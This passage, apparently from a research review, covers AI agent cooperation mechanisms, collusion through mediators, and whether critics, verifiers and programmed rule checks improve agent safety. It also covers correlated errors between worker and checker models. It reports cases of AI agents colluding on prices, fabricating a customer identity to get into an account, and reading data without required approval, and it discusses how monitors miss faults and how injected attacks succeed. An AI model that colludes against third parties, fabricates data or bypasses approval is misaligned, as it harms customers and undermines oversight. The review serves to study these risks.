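With no mechanism, all the models except GPT-4o defected nearly all the time. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most games. These are the average points per player, with all models equally common:

| Game | If all defect | If all cooperate | No mechanism | Mediation | Contracts |
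|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1 | 2 | 1.10 | 1.83 | 1.84 |
| Public Goods | 1 | 1.5 | 1.02 | 1.24 | 1.44 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 2 | 5 | 2.19 | 4.00 | 4.13 |
| Trust Game | 4 | 10 | 4.56 | 8.83 | 8.67 |

Tewolde and colleagues also express the results as a share of the possible gain from cooperation, where 0% is the payoff if everyone defects and 100% the payoff if everyone cooperates:

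| Mechanism | All models equally common | After selection for payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2% | 2.1% |
| Reputation, with partners' own records and those of their earlier partners | 22.7% | Not calculated |
| Reputation, with partners' own records only | 32.1% | Not calculated |
| Repetition | 58.7% | 99.2% |
| Mediation | 69.5% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80.1% | 99.9% |

Contracts did better than mediation overall, but almost all of the difference comes from Public Goods, the only game with three players. Public Goods was also one of two games in which the models often proposed poor mediators. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Trust Game, 80% to 89% of the proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for every player to delegate, and the rate was about 22% lower in the other two games.

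Some models also failed to use good mediators. GPT-4o gained only 24% of the possible benefit from mediation, compared with 87% for Gemini with reasoning. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that delegating was the best choice but still randomised its action to "stay unpredictable".

Contracts can move points from one agent to another, so an agent can end up worse off than if everyone had defected, which averages across agents hide. In Public Goods with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 points, although this estimate is very uncertain, while Qwen averaged 1.78, more than it could have earned from full cooperation without payments. In the Trust Game, the average also doesn't show whether the players cooperated fairly, because if the first player invests, their total is 20 points whether the second player shares the returns or keeps everything.

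### What selection for payoff does

The last column of the table comes from a calculation of what would happen if users kept switching to models that earn more. It starts with equal shares of all six models and runs for 1,000 steps. At each step, models that earn more than average become more common, and the others become rarer. The models themselves don't learn or change.

Without a mechanism, this selection removes the few cooperators because defectors exploit them. Under mediation, it supports cooperation by favouring models that delegate reliably. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two delegators earn 2 points each, while a model that keeps defecting gets only 1 point against a delegator under the plan described above.

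This result is encouraging if the worry is that competition will make agents more selfish. But the experiment selected among only six models, none of them built to exploit a mediator, and Tewolde and colleagues leave tests with purpose-built agents to future work. Their rules also prevented some kinds of abuse. A mediator had to choose the same action for every delegator and could see only how many there were, so an agent couldn't propose a mediator that favoured it by name.

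### The theorem behind the mechanisms

Tewolde and colleagues prove that mediation can support any outcome that every player prefers to some Nash equilibrium of the original game. If every player delegates, the mediator carries out the better outcome. If any player stays out, the mediator plays the old equilibrium on behalf of those who delegated. A player that stays out can get no more than it would in the old equilibrium, so it prefers to delegate. The Prisoner's Dilemma mediator is a simple case of this.

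The result also covers the stages before the game. Agents have reason to propose this mediator, approve it and delegate to it if they expect the others to do the same. The same holds for contracts. It also holds for repetition and the fuller version of reputation if another round is likely enough.

The theorem shows that cooperation can be an equilibrium, but under all these mechanisms it is still also an equilibrium for everyone to defect. This helps explain how reputation could recover less than a third of the possible gain in the experiments while mediation recovered more than two thirds. The theorem also assumes that agents find and use the right plan, which GPT-4o often failed to do.

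The Prisoner's Dilemma is also an unusually easy case, because delegating to the mediator is at least as good as any other choice, whatever the other agent does. Tewolde and colleagues note that no mediator can achieve this in the Traveler's Dilemma or the Trust Game, where an agent's best choice still depends on whether it expects the others to delegate.

### Whether settlement mediators improve agreement

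A settlement mediator is useful when the parties could all gain from a deal but have trouble finding one. *ProMediate* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested this with simulated negotiations among several parties, all played by Claude Sonnet 4. The six scenarios came from Harvard training materials and covered topics such as drug prices and environmental policy.

They compared no mediator with two versions of a mediator running on GPT-4.1. The "generic" version had simple instructions about when and how to speak. The "social" version looked for specific problems, such as misunderstandings or anger, and picked a strategy to address them. GPT-4.1 also rated how far the parties agreed, from 0 to 1, so the same model served as mediator and judge. These are the increases from the start to the end of the conversation, in percentage points, averaged over 30 conversations per condition:

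| Parties' style | No mediator | Generic mediator | Social mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating | 18.7 | 20.1 | 22.6 |
| Avoiding difficult topics | 17.5 | 14.3 | 13.3 |
| No assigned style | 11.4 | 10.9 | 11.4 |
| Competing | 6.8 | 7.0 | 10.7 |

The social mediator seems to have helped competing and accommodating parties, made no difference to those with no assigned style, and hindered those that preferred to put off difficult topics. The study reports no margins of error for its main results, so chance may explain some of these differences.

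Liu and colleagues emphasise that the social mediator was also faster. With competing parties, it responded 3.7 seconds after agreement fell, compared with 16.0 seconds for the generic mediator. But the experiment couldn't show whether mediation leads to earlier settlements, because the researchers set the length of each conversation according to the number of parties and issues. Agreement gained per turn on a topic rose slightly with competing parties, from 0.50 to 0.57 points, but fell from 1.17 to 0.48 with avoiding parties.

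Responding sooner didn't make each intervention more useful either. In three of the four settings, agreement improved less after the social mediator spoke than after the generic one did. Ratings of how well an intervention addressed the parties' problems had almost no correlation (0.01) with its effect on agreement. Liu and colleagues suggest that good mediation can reveal hidden disagreements and so reduce agreement at first. That is plausible, but messages that merely sound like good mediation may also get high ratings.

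In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026), 164 people played the seller in a dispute over a basketball jersey, and GPT-4o played the buyer. Talks failed in 47.3% of disputes with a GPT-5 mediator, 54.2% with no mediator and 58.0% with an untrained human mediator. These differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.53).

The GPT-5 mediator calmed the sellers somewhat. Their negative emotion, as rated by a model, fell from 0.24 before the mediator's messages to 0.18 after them, and did not fall significantly in the other conditions. The mediator also suggested trade-offs at 38% of opportunities, compared with 7% for the human mediators. When the two sides cared about different issues, the disputes it mediated tended to end with higher combined scores than those mediated by humans, but the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.056). That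 analysis left out the disputes without a mediator, so it doesn't show that the mediator produced better deals than the parties would have reached alone.

A language model may also be useful before negotiations begin. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) compared a language model with professional mediators in preparing people to negotiate. Participants reported similar trust and confidence with both, and the model estimated their preferences with 36% less error. However, participants' reports are not evidence that the preparation led to better agreements.

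Parties may accept a mediator's proposal even if they dislike it. In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) simulated mediation in 330 real civil disputes from China. They measured the parties' satisfaction separately from whether all of them accepted the final proposal, and report signs of "surface-level consensus".

*Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) points out that a majority of agents may arrive at the same incorrect answer. A mediator at the booking desk might likewise persuade the two agents to settle on a $100 refund when the policy entitles the customer to $200.

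### How a mediator can sustain a cartel

The customer loses because she is not a party to the settlement. Delegation mediators have the same problem, because a mediator that helps agents cooperate can also help them collude. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses "collusion" for unwanted cooperation between AI systems, including cooperation that benefits the agents at a third party's expense.

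Suppose the two airlines are now choosing fares. Cooperating means keeping the fare high, and defecting means undercutting the other airline. The payoffs are the same as before: each airline gets 2 if both keep fares high and 1 if both undercut, and if only one undercuts, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. The same mediator therefore works, and it is still an equilibrium for both airlines to delegate to it. But high fares now hurt the passengers. If passengers lose 4 points in total when fares are high, the mediator raises the airlines' combined payoff from 2 to 4 but lowers the total for everyone from 2 to 0.

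One of CoopEval's games, the Traveler's Dilemma, already has this form. In its background story, the players are two sellers and the numbers they choose are prices, so "cooperation" means keeping prices high. Mediation raised the average payoff from 2.19 to 4.00. The models designed and used a mediator that would fix prices, though not knowingly, since their instructions mentioned only numbers and points. Tewolde and colleagues acknowledge the risk of collusion and recommend using their research with caution.

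Agents may also knowingly try to fix prices. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) cites a report by the AI-agent testing company Andon Labs that Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to rival agents in a simulated vending business. Those agents had no mediator to enforce a deal.

One reply to the cartel objection is that collusion among agents tends to break down in realistic markets. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that three patient language-model agents kept prices 36% above the competitive level, but four kept them only 11% above it and five only 3%. Pairing a patient agent with a short-sighted one reduced the gap to about 10%, and pairing language models with a different type of learning program prevented lasting collusion.

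However, a mediator could remove several of these obstacles. Without one, agents that collude must signal their intentions through prices and care enough about the future to resist undercutting. With the airline mediator, agents can read the plan, and delegating is in their interest even if they play only once. Large groups might still find it hard to agree on a plan, as the weaker results in Public Goods suggest. But evidence that collusion is fragile without a mediator is little reason to expect it to be fragile with one.

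### Whose interests the mediator counts

A better reply is that the harm comes from the mediator's goal, so someone other than the players could design the mediator. In CoopEval, only the players wrote the plans and voted on them. An airport authority or regulator could instead offer a mediator that takes passengers into account.

This works when the airlines and their passengers want the same thing. In the first example, passengers with late connections benefit when airlines hold flights for each other. It fails when the airlines set fares, because a mediator that weighs passengers' interests would keep fares low and give each airline 1 point. The airlines can get that without delegating, and they could get 2 from a mediator that serves only them. An agent free to stay out will delegate only if it expects to do at least as well as otherwise, which limits what a mediator can do for anyone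 else.

The usual measure of a mediator's success does not capture this conflict. Ivanov and colleagues report that symmetric games always have a mediated equilibrium that maximises social welfare, but this measure includes only the players' welfare. In the fares example, the equilibrium with the highest welfare is therefore the cartel.

Limiting a mediator to agents that consent doesn't protect the agents that don't, either. McAleer, Lanier and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator*, consider diners who reserve tables at restaurants with limited seats. A mediator can see everyone's choices but can change only the bookings of diners who delegate to it. The other diners make their own choices, but a mediator of this kind could give its clients the last seats at a popular restaurant and leave the other diners without a table.

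Protecting outsiders therefore requires a rule that the mediator's clients can't opt out of, and a governor to enforce it. If using the fare-fixing mediator carried an expected penalty of more than 1 point, each airline would do better without it. Institutional AI took this approach to collusion between firms, with partial success. More generally, *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes adapting the measures that societies use against human cartels. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) argues that agents should need certification before making market decisions. It notes that the law often tolerates *tacit* collusion, in which firms keep prices high without an explicit agreement, because it is normally difficult and unstable for people. A regulator could require certification for mediators as well.

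Unlike tacit collusion, a public plan gives a regulator something to inspect. But the regulator can't tell from the plan alone whether a mediator is harmful. The plan could read "A0 if both delegate, A1 if only one does" for both held flights and fares, so the regulator also has to know how A0 affects people who aren't in the game.

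## Whether stopping an unsafe action leads to a safe result

The second premise of the argument for checking is that intervening leads to a better outcome than leaving the work alone. Two experiments from early 2026 tested this, one with a critic that predicts failure and one with a verifier that enforces rules.

### The break-even failure rate

The effect of an intervention shows up when the same tasks run with and without it. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, made this comparison for a critic that interrupts agents while they work. One of their runs used 100 questions from HotPotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several articles:

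| | Failed with critic | Succeeded with critic |
|---|---|---|
| Failed without critic | 35 | 7 |
| Succeeded without critic | 11 | 47 |

The critic rescued 7 of the 42 failing runs, a recovery rate *r* of 17%. It ruined 11 of the 58 succeeding runs, a disruption rate *d* of 19%. Zhang's formula for revised drafts also works for whole runs. With *p* as the failure rate without the critic:

change in success = *p* × *r* − (1 − *p*) × *d*

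Here that is 0.07 − 0.11, or a loss of four points. The critic breaks even when the two terms are equal, which happens at a failure rate of:

*p* = *d* / (*r* + *d*)

With these rates, break-even is at 53%. The agent failed only 42% of the time, so the critic did more harm than good.

### An accurate critic that lowered success

The critic was a small language model with 0.6 billion parameters. Vasudev and colleagues trained it on 7,636 steps from agents' runs on HotPotQA and GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing and other tools. Each step's label recorded whether the run eventually succeeded. The critic had an AUROC of 0.94 on tasks it had not seen in training.

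The critic intervened when it put the chance of failure above 60%. A *rollback* undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again. A *warning* left the action in place and told the agent to reconsider. The critic could intervene up to three times in a run of at most 15 steps. The researchers tried both kinds of intervention with the critic's raw probabilities and with recalibrated ones, for four versions in total. They also tested the critic on ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks that it had not trained on, so the AUROC of 0.94 doesn't describe its accuracy there.

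| Benchmark | Agent's model | Success without critic | Change in points, worst to best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | −7.3 to −2.3 |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | −3.6 to 0.0 |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | −29.3 to −25.5 |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | −10.0 to −4.4 |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | −11.1 to −3.3 |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | −34.5 to −30.0 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | +1.1 to +2.8 |
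| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | −1.3 to +1.1 |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | −0.8 to +0.5 |

No version improved any agent on HotPotQA or GAIA. The only clear gains were for Qwen on ALFWorld, where it failed almost every task without help.

Vasudev and colleagues propose running a small pilot before deploying a critic. In their ALFWorld pilot of 50 tasks, Qwen failed 89% of the time, and the critic had a recovery rate of 12% and a disruption rate of 56%. The critic therefore breaks even at a failure rate of 0.56 / 0.68, or 82%. Qwen's failure rate was higher, so the critic should help, and the formula gives a gain of 0.107 − 0.062, or 4.5 points.

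The pilot correctly predicted a gain but overestimated its size. Qwen failed 94% of the time on the full set of 202 tasks, which at the pilot's rates implies a gain of about 8 points, but the best version gained only 2.8. The pilot's disruption rate was imprecise because Qwen succeeded on only about five of the 50 tasks in each run. The 2.8-point gain is also uncertain, because it is the best result from four versions and its p-value of 0.014 is above the 0.0125 threshold set by the usual correction for four comparisons.

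### Why the interruptions did so much damage

Vasudev and colleagues report that in every run the critic ruined, the agent would otherwise have answered correctly within its first two steps. In one run, the question was which "Roseanne" star appears in *Scream 2*. The agent had the right answer immediately, but the critic interrupted it and it started searching instead. The search led to more interruptions, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. On HotPotQA, the critic raised the share of MiniMax runs that ended with no answer from 3.3% to 46.1%. Forcing the agent to give its best answer at the last step would probably have made the loss much smaller.

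The researchers conclude that the critic's accuracy matters less than how well the agent copes with interruptions. In one supporting comparison, Qwen answered 57.0% of HotPotQA questions correctly with no interruptions, 51.0% when the critic interrupted it, and 49.0% when they interrupted it at random just as often. Raising the critic's threshold didn't bring success back to 57%, and the best setting reached 54%.

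But accuracy still matters a great deal. A critic that predicted failure perfectly would never interrupt a run that was going to succeed, so *d* would be zero and the gain would be *p* × *r*. The researchers estimate that this maximum gain for rollback on HotPotQA would be 7.7 points for Qwen, 4.7 for GLM and 4.0 for MiniMax. For MiniMax, a perfect critic would turn a loss of at least 25.5 points into a gain of 4.0.

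An AUROC of 0.94 is also of little use for judging how often a critic interrupts sound work, because that depends on the threshold, which AUROC doesn't take into account. In the 100-question test above, the critic interrupted work on 78 questions at least three times each. Only 42 of the 100 attempts would have failed without the critic, so it repeatedly interrupted at least 36 that would have succeeded.

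### Safe and unsafe success

In these benchmarks, failure means a wrong answer or an unfinished task, not a broken rule. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, tested rule enforcement with the airline booking desk from τ-bench and a similar retail desk. They compared three designs:

- **Single agent.** One model talks to the customer and calls the tools, with nothing checking it.
- **Verifier.** A planner suggests the next step, an actor writes the reply or tool call, and a verifier approves or rejects it.
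- **Verifier with rules.** The design is the same, but the verifier's prompt also contains the desk's rules.

The same model plays every role. The researchers used two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, and ran every combination of model and design three times on 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks, or 2,970 episodes in total. After a rejection, the actor can try again. If the verifier rejects three proposals in a row, the third goes through anyway, but this happened in only 28 episodes.

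The researchers call a success *unsafe* if the final database is correct but the agent commits at least one violation along the way. The study counts three kinds of violation: making changes before verifying the customer's identity, making an irreversible change without the customer's explicit agreement, and making up identifiers or other data. These are the shares of episodes that ended in safe and unsafe success:

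| Model and desk | Single agent (safe / unsafe) | Verifier (safe / unsafe) | Verifier with rules (safe / unsafe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0% / 22.7% | 0.7% / 24.7% | 0.0% / 23.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 0.0% / 21.2% | 0.0% / 20.0% | 0.6% / 20.9% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% / 28.0% | 5.3% / 20.7% | 4.7% / 20.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 2.6% / 2.3% | 4.4% / 1.2% | 2.9% / 2.6% |

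The highest rate of safe success was 5.3% (eight of 150 episodes), compared with one of 150 for the single agent. Giving the verifier the rules brought no clear improvement.

The designs with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the single agent. For GPT-OSS-20B at the airline desk, the average rose from about 32,500 tokens per episode to 90,100 with the rules. Sah and colleagues call this increase the "verifier tax", but part of it comes from the planner, which the single agent doesn't have.

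### Two figures that are hard to reconcile

Sah and colleagues report that the verifier intercepted 94.1% of forbidden proposals from GPT-OSS-20B at the retail desk, but that 93.7% of episodes with the same model and desk contained made-up data. It is hard to see how nearly every episode contained a violation if the verifier stopped nearly every forbidden proposal.

The two figures measure different things. The interception rate is per proposal, although the paper's introduction and conclusion describe it as a share of episodes. If an agent makes several forbidden proposals in an episode, the verifier can stop most of them and still let one through.

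This can't explain the whole difference. The 93.7% covers all three designs, so even if every single-agent episode contained made-up data, about 91% of the episodes with a verifier did too. If each forbidden proposal had a 5.9% chance of getting through, an agent would have to make about 39 of them per episode to reach 91%. These episodes averaged about 26 model calls, including those of the planner and the verifier. The paper also lists 345 interventions in the 690 episodes, so at least half of the episodes had none.

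Alternatively, the table of violations may have the wrong label. Elsewhere, the paper describes the 93% as a share of violations or of unsafe successes. If it is a share of unsafe successes, only about a fifth of all episodes would need to contain made-up data, and about four forbidden proposals per episode would be enough.

The verifier may also have been unable to detect this kind of fault. In the paper's main example, a retail customer doesn't want to share personal details, so the agent looks up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345 and gets into an account. That episode had no verifier, but the verifier's printed instructions require it to approve tools that search for a customer's ID, so it would have had to approve this lookup. The prompt also has slots only for the plan and the proposed action. Unless the verifier got the conversation some other way, it couldn't tell whether the customer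 had given that name.

The audit that labelled the violations may also have been too strict. The paper prints a full airline conversation as an example of safe recovery by GPT-OSS-20B with the rule-aware verifier. The customer gives a user ID and asks for a refund that the policy forbids. The verifier blocks the refund, and the agent explains the rule, transfers the customer to a human and gets full marks. Yet the results show no safe successes for this model and verifier at the airline desk. The study's definition of made-up data includes identifiers that don't come from the database. If the audit applied this to IDs that customers supplied, it would have marked many harmless episodes as unsafe.

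The 94.1% is therefore not good evidence that the verifier recognised most violations, and the safe success rates may be too low.

### Whether agents recovered after a block

Sah and colleagues argue that verifiers can identify violations but agents can't then find a permitted alternative. They measure recovery as the share of episodes with an intervention that ended in success. This share ranged from almost zero to about 21%.

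However, these agents seldom succeeded even when nothing went wrong. Across the designs with a verifier, episodes without tool errors succeeded 21.3% of the time when there were no rejections and 18.7% of the time when there were. The rejections may have made little difference, but it is impossible to be sure because this study, unlike that of Vasudev and colleagues, doesn't compare each blocked episode with the same task without a block.

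Some of the lowest figures also come from very few cases. GPT-OSS-20B had only three safety rejections at the retail desk and recovered from none of them. At the airline desk, it recovered from 8 of 25.

### Rule checks on stronger models

Later tests used stronger models and programmed rules instead of a prompted verifier. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, built FORGE, a program that checks each action against written rules before the action takes effect. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, used four short checks that read the database and reject forbidden changes. Both teams used τ²-bench, a newer version of τ-bench:

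| Test | Agent's model | Success without rule checks | With rule checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palumbo and colleagues, airline | Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.5% | 86.0% |
| | GPT-5.2 | 63.0% | 77.5% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.5% | 81.0% |
| Palumbo and colleagues, retail | Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.4% | 89.0% |
| | GPT-5.2 | 82.9% | 86.0% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 87.5% | 87.3% |
| Reddy and colleagues, airline | GPT-4o-mini | 29.6% | 42.0% |
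| | GPT-5.2 | 61.2% | 71.6% |

Reddy and colleagues repeated the GPT-4o-mini test with three times as many trials and got almost the same gain. They didn't repeat the GPT-5.2 test, but FORGE produced a similar gain for that model with a different set of rules.

Blocks raised success here because a forbidden change leaves the database in the wrong state, so a run in which the agent proposes one will almost certainly fail unless the change is blocked. A correct block therefore can't ruin a run that would have succeeded, and only false alarms contribute to *d*. In the HotPotQA runs, by contrast, the critic often interrupted agents that already had the right answer.

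The benefit depends on how precise the rules are. In Reddy and colleagues' audit, the rule on cancellations was right all 161 times it blocked an action, while the rule on baggage was right only 2 times out of 42. Removing the baggage rule raised success by three points.

Stronger models also seem to recover better when one of these checks blocks an action. On tasks with at least one block, the checks raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 13.8% to 33.1% and GPT-5.2's from 33.3% to 66.7%. That is a net reduction in failures of about 22% for GPT-4o-mini and 50% for GPT-5.2. The comparison is rough because the tasks weren't the same for both models. On one task, GPT-4o-mini kept repeating the blocked request and failed all five trials.

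The retail results are weaker because many retail tools already refuse forbidden changes. When Reddy and colleagues added their own retail checks, GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 37 of 64 trials, compared with 40 without them. They trace most of the drop to a coding mistake that made one check block corrected requests the tool would have accepted.

Programmed rules also avoid most of the verifier tax. Palumbo and colleagues report that FORGE's decisions usually took under a millisecond and added less than 4% to the cost of a customer-service task. The large increase in *The Verifier Tax* came from extra model calls, which verification doesn't always require.

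Palumbo and colleagues also tested FORGE on MALADE, a group of five agents that work together to judge whether a type of drug affects a health outcome. The agents need a supervisor's approval before they read a drug-label database. In 15 trials, they read it without approval 40 times when FORGE was off and never when it was on. When FORGE blocked a request, the agent asked for approval and tried again. The agents gave the right answer in every trial with and without FORGE, though FORGE raised the average cost by about a fifth. These blocks were easy to recover from because the agent could always fix the problem by asking for approval.

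These tests give programmed rules favourable conditions. The airline's policy determines both what the rules forbid and how the benchmark scores the result. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test their checks on a separate set of tasks. Real policies contain more rules for which software can't tell from the records whether an action is allowed.

### Suggesting a repair

When a verifier rejects an action, it can either just refuse it or also tell the agent how to fix it. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches using five Qwen models on τ²-bench. The system checks each tool call against programmed rules. One version tells the agent only that the call didn't run, while the other also names the rule and gives a hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm.

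| | No checks | Bare refusal | Refusal with hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Blocked actions that the agent later completed properly | – | 5.5% | 9.1% |

The hint helped agents meet the missing requirement, but they still met it for fewer than one in ten blocked actions. The rise in task success from 68.9% to 70.9% could be due to chance.

Unlike the rule checks above, these checks didn't raise the success rate. One likely reason is that they prevented few harmful changes, so they could turn few failing runs into successes. Without checks, the agents made at least 33 forbidden changes in 1,390 episodes. The two versions with checks stopped 1,702 calls, but many of those calls would probably have failed or changed nothing anyway.

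Sankar and colleagues also wrote a program that searches for a permitted version of a blocked call, such as sending a refund to the original payment method instead of a different one. It found one for 88 of the 252 calls that had the wrong values, or about 5% of all the calls the rules refused. They ran the search after the episodes ended, so it is unknown whether agents would have used these repairs successfully.

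Longer advice from a critic doesn't always help. When Vasudev and colleagues replaced the critic's standard warning with a longer, more specific one on HotPotQA, Qwen's success rate rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below the 57.0% it reached with no critic. MiniMax's rate fell from 36.7% to 24.7%.

A system can also prepare for recovery before the agent makes a mistake. In He, Desai and colleagues' *Soteria* (2026), the agent first writes a plan, and a program checks that every path through it obeys the rules and can reach an end. If the agent later departs from the plan and proposes a forbidden action, a monitor blocks it and the agent can look up the remaining permitted steps. Across 207 tasks and four models, Soteria had no rule violations and 1.7 times the average success of the best alternatives. There were no violations because the monitor blocks any call that breaks the rules. The higher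 success may come as much from having a good plan as from recovering after a block.

### Tracing where a value came from

Sah and colleagues recommend rejecting any identifier that doesn't appear in the results of an earlier tool call. This would stop an agent from using a made-up order number. However, the first lookup in a conversation has to use something the customer provided, such as an email address, so the check must also accept values from the customer's messages. It would still reject "John Doe", because the customer never gave that name.

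The same approach can limit what an agent does with real values. One rule in *Soteria* requires a refund amount to come from an earlier lookup of the same reservation.

Palumbo and colleagues tested rules of this kind on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides attackers' instructions in tool results. Their rules check whether the user asked for an action and trace where each detail, such as the recipient, came from. For a GPT-4o agent whose prompt already repeated the user's request, the rules cut successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%, but they also reduced success on ordinary tasks from 83.7% to 62.5%. A cruder policy, which blocks important actions once the agent has read untrusted text, reduced ordinary success to 33.2%.

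### Choosing among finished attempts

A critic can also avoid interrupting the agent by letting it finish several attempts and picking the best one. Vasudev and colleagues estimated the most that this could achieve with two attempts on HotPotQA:

| Agent's model | Gain from perfectly timed rollbacks | Gain from a perfect choice between two attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 7.7 points | 11.0 points |
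| GLM-4.7 | 4.7 points | 6.7 points |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 4.0 points | 11.0 points |

Choosing has more potential, but both columns assume perfect judgement. When the researchers had the real critic choose between a successful attempt and a failed one, it picked the successful one on 7 of 11 questions for GLM and 2 of 8 for Qwen. These samples are too small to show whether the critic does better than chance.

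Without a critic, Qwen fails on the first attempt and succeeds on the second for an estimated 11 questions in 100, and the reverse happens for about as many. The 7 recoveries and 11 disruptions in the run of 100 questions may therefore partly reflect ordinary variation between attempts. A pilot should also run the agent twice without the critic to measure how many outcomes change anyway.

This method suits answers, drafts and code, but not actions in the world. The booking desk can't cancel a customer's ticket twice and keep the better result. To compare two attempts, it would need a copy of the database where the agent could try both, and a simulated customer to agree to the changes.

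### When a blocked task is still a gain

So far, success has meant finishing the task, but a block can make a system safer even if the task fails. If the booking agent can't make a permitted change and transfers the customer to a human, the customer loses a few minutes. According to *PolicyGuide* (2026), τ²-bench also includes tasks where the agent succeeds only by refusing the request.

Whether a block is worth the lost work depends on how harmful the action would have been and how common such actions are. Sankar and colleagues tested an extreme case on a benchmark of attacks, using rules that let agents read data but not change anything. The success rate of attacks through direct instructions fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, and success on ordinary tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. If one request in 100 is an attack, these rules stop about 77 ordinary tasks for each successful attack they prevent,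 so they are worthwhile only if a successful attack does more harm than those tasks do good. That may be true of a bank transfer system but probably not of a booking desk. In the telecom part of the benchmark, where ordinary tasks rarely required changes, the same rules cut the attack success rate from 55.1% to 2.4% without reducing success on ordinary tasks.

Blocking an action can cause harm. Suppose a customer wants to cancel a flight and book another, and the verifier allows the cancellation but blocks the new booking. The customer is left with no flight, which may be worse than doing nothing or breaking the rule. Checking the whole plan before the first irreversible step, as Soteria does, can prevent this kind of failure, while a verifier that checks one action at a time can't.

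Blocking an unsafe action also doesn't complete work that the agent left unfinished. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a set of customer-management tasks, agents avoided every forbidden action in 91.2% of the trials that tested for them. Most of the failures in those trials came from incomplete work, so a verifier that blocked every forbidden action would have prevented few of them.

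## Checkers that share the workers' blind spots

The third premise of the argument for checking is that the checker detects faults that the workers miss. This is doubtful when both run on the same model, or on models trained on similar data.

### How correlation raises the joint miss rate

Suppose two verifiers at the booking desk each miss a share *m* of forbidden flight changes, and their misses have correlation ρ. If ρ is 0, the misses are independent, and if it is 1, both verifiers miss exactly the same changes. In general:

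share that both miss = *m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*)

The first term is the joint miss rate for independent verifiers. The second is the covariance of their misses, which equals ρ times the variance *m*(1 − *m*). If each verifier misses 20% of forbidden changes:

| Correlation | Missed by both | Share of one verifier's misses that the other catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.2 | 7.2% | 64% |
| 0.39 | 10.2% | 49% |
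| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

The formula also applies to a worker and its checker. If the intake agent misreads 20% of fare codes and a verifier that rereads them also misreads 20%, both are wrong on 4% of codes when their errors are independent and on 12% when the correlation is 0.5. A verifier that compares the two readings can still catch some of these cases, because the two agents may misread the same code differently. The risk therefore depends on how often models fail on the same cases and how often they then give the same wrong answer.

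### How often models give the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, took pairs of models that had both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly and counted how often they had picked the same wrong option. They used results from two public leaderboards, one of them run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong option | Expected from random choice |
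|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Random choice is a weak baseline for agreement on wrong answers, since some wrong options are more plausible than others and people who get a question wrong would also tend to choose the same ones. Whatever the cause of the agreement, a checker that favors the same wrong option as the worker will pass the worker's answer.

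Using models from different developers reduced shared errors only a little. On HELM, two models from the same company agreed on their errors 2.2 percentage points more often than otherwise similar models from different companies. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the difference was 6.6 points, and sharing a base architecture added another 7.6. Accuracy had a larger effect on HELM, where two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their errors about 13.5 points more often than two average models.

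Models from different companies also aren't guaranteed to be different. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that better models make more similar mistakes. Their measure, CAPA, compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance, given their accuracy:

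CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, two independent models that each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly will both be right on 64% and pick the same wrong option on about 1.3%, so they agree by chance on 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80%, CAPA is 0.147 / 0.347, or 0.42. The full version uses the probability each model gives to every option, not just its top choice. Across 130 models, CAPA between models from different developers rose with their accuracy. Similarity rose only slightly on harder questions, so the difficulty of the questions that accurate models still get wrong probably doesn't explain the trend.

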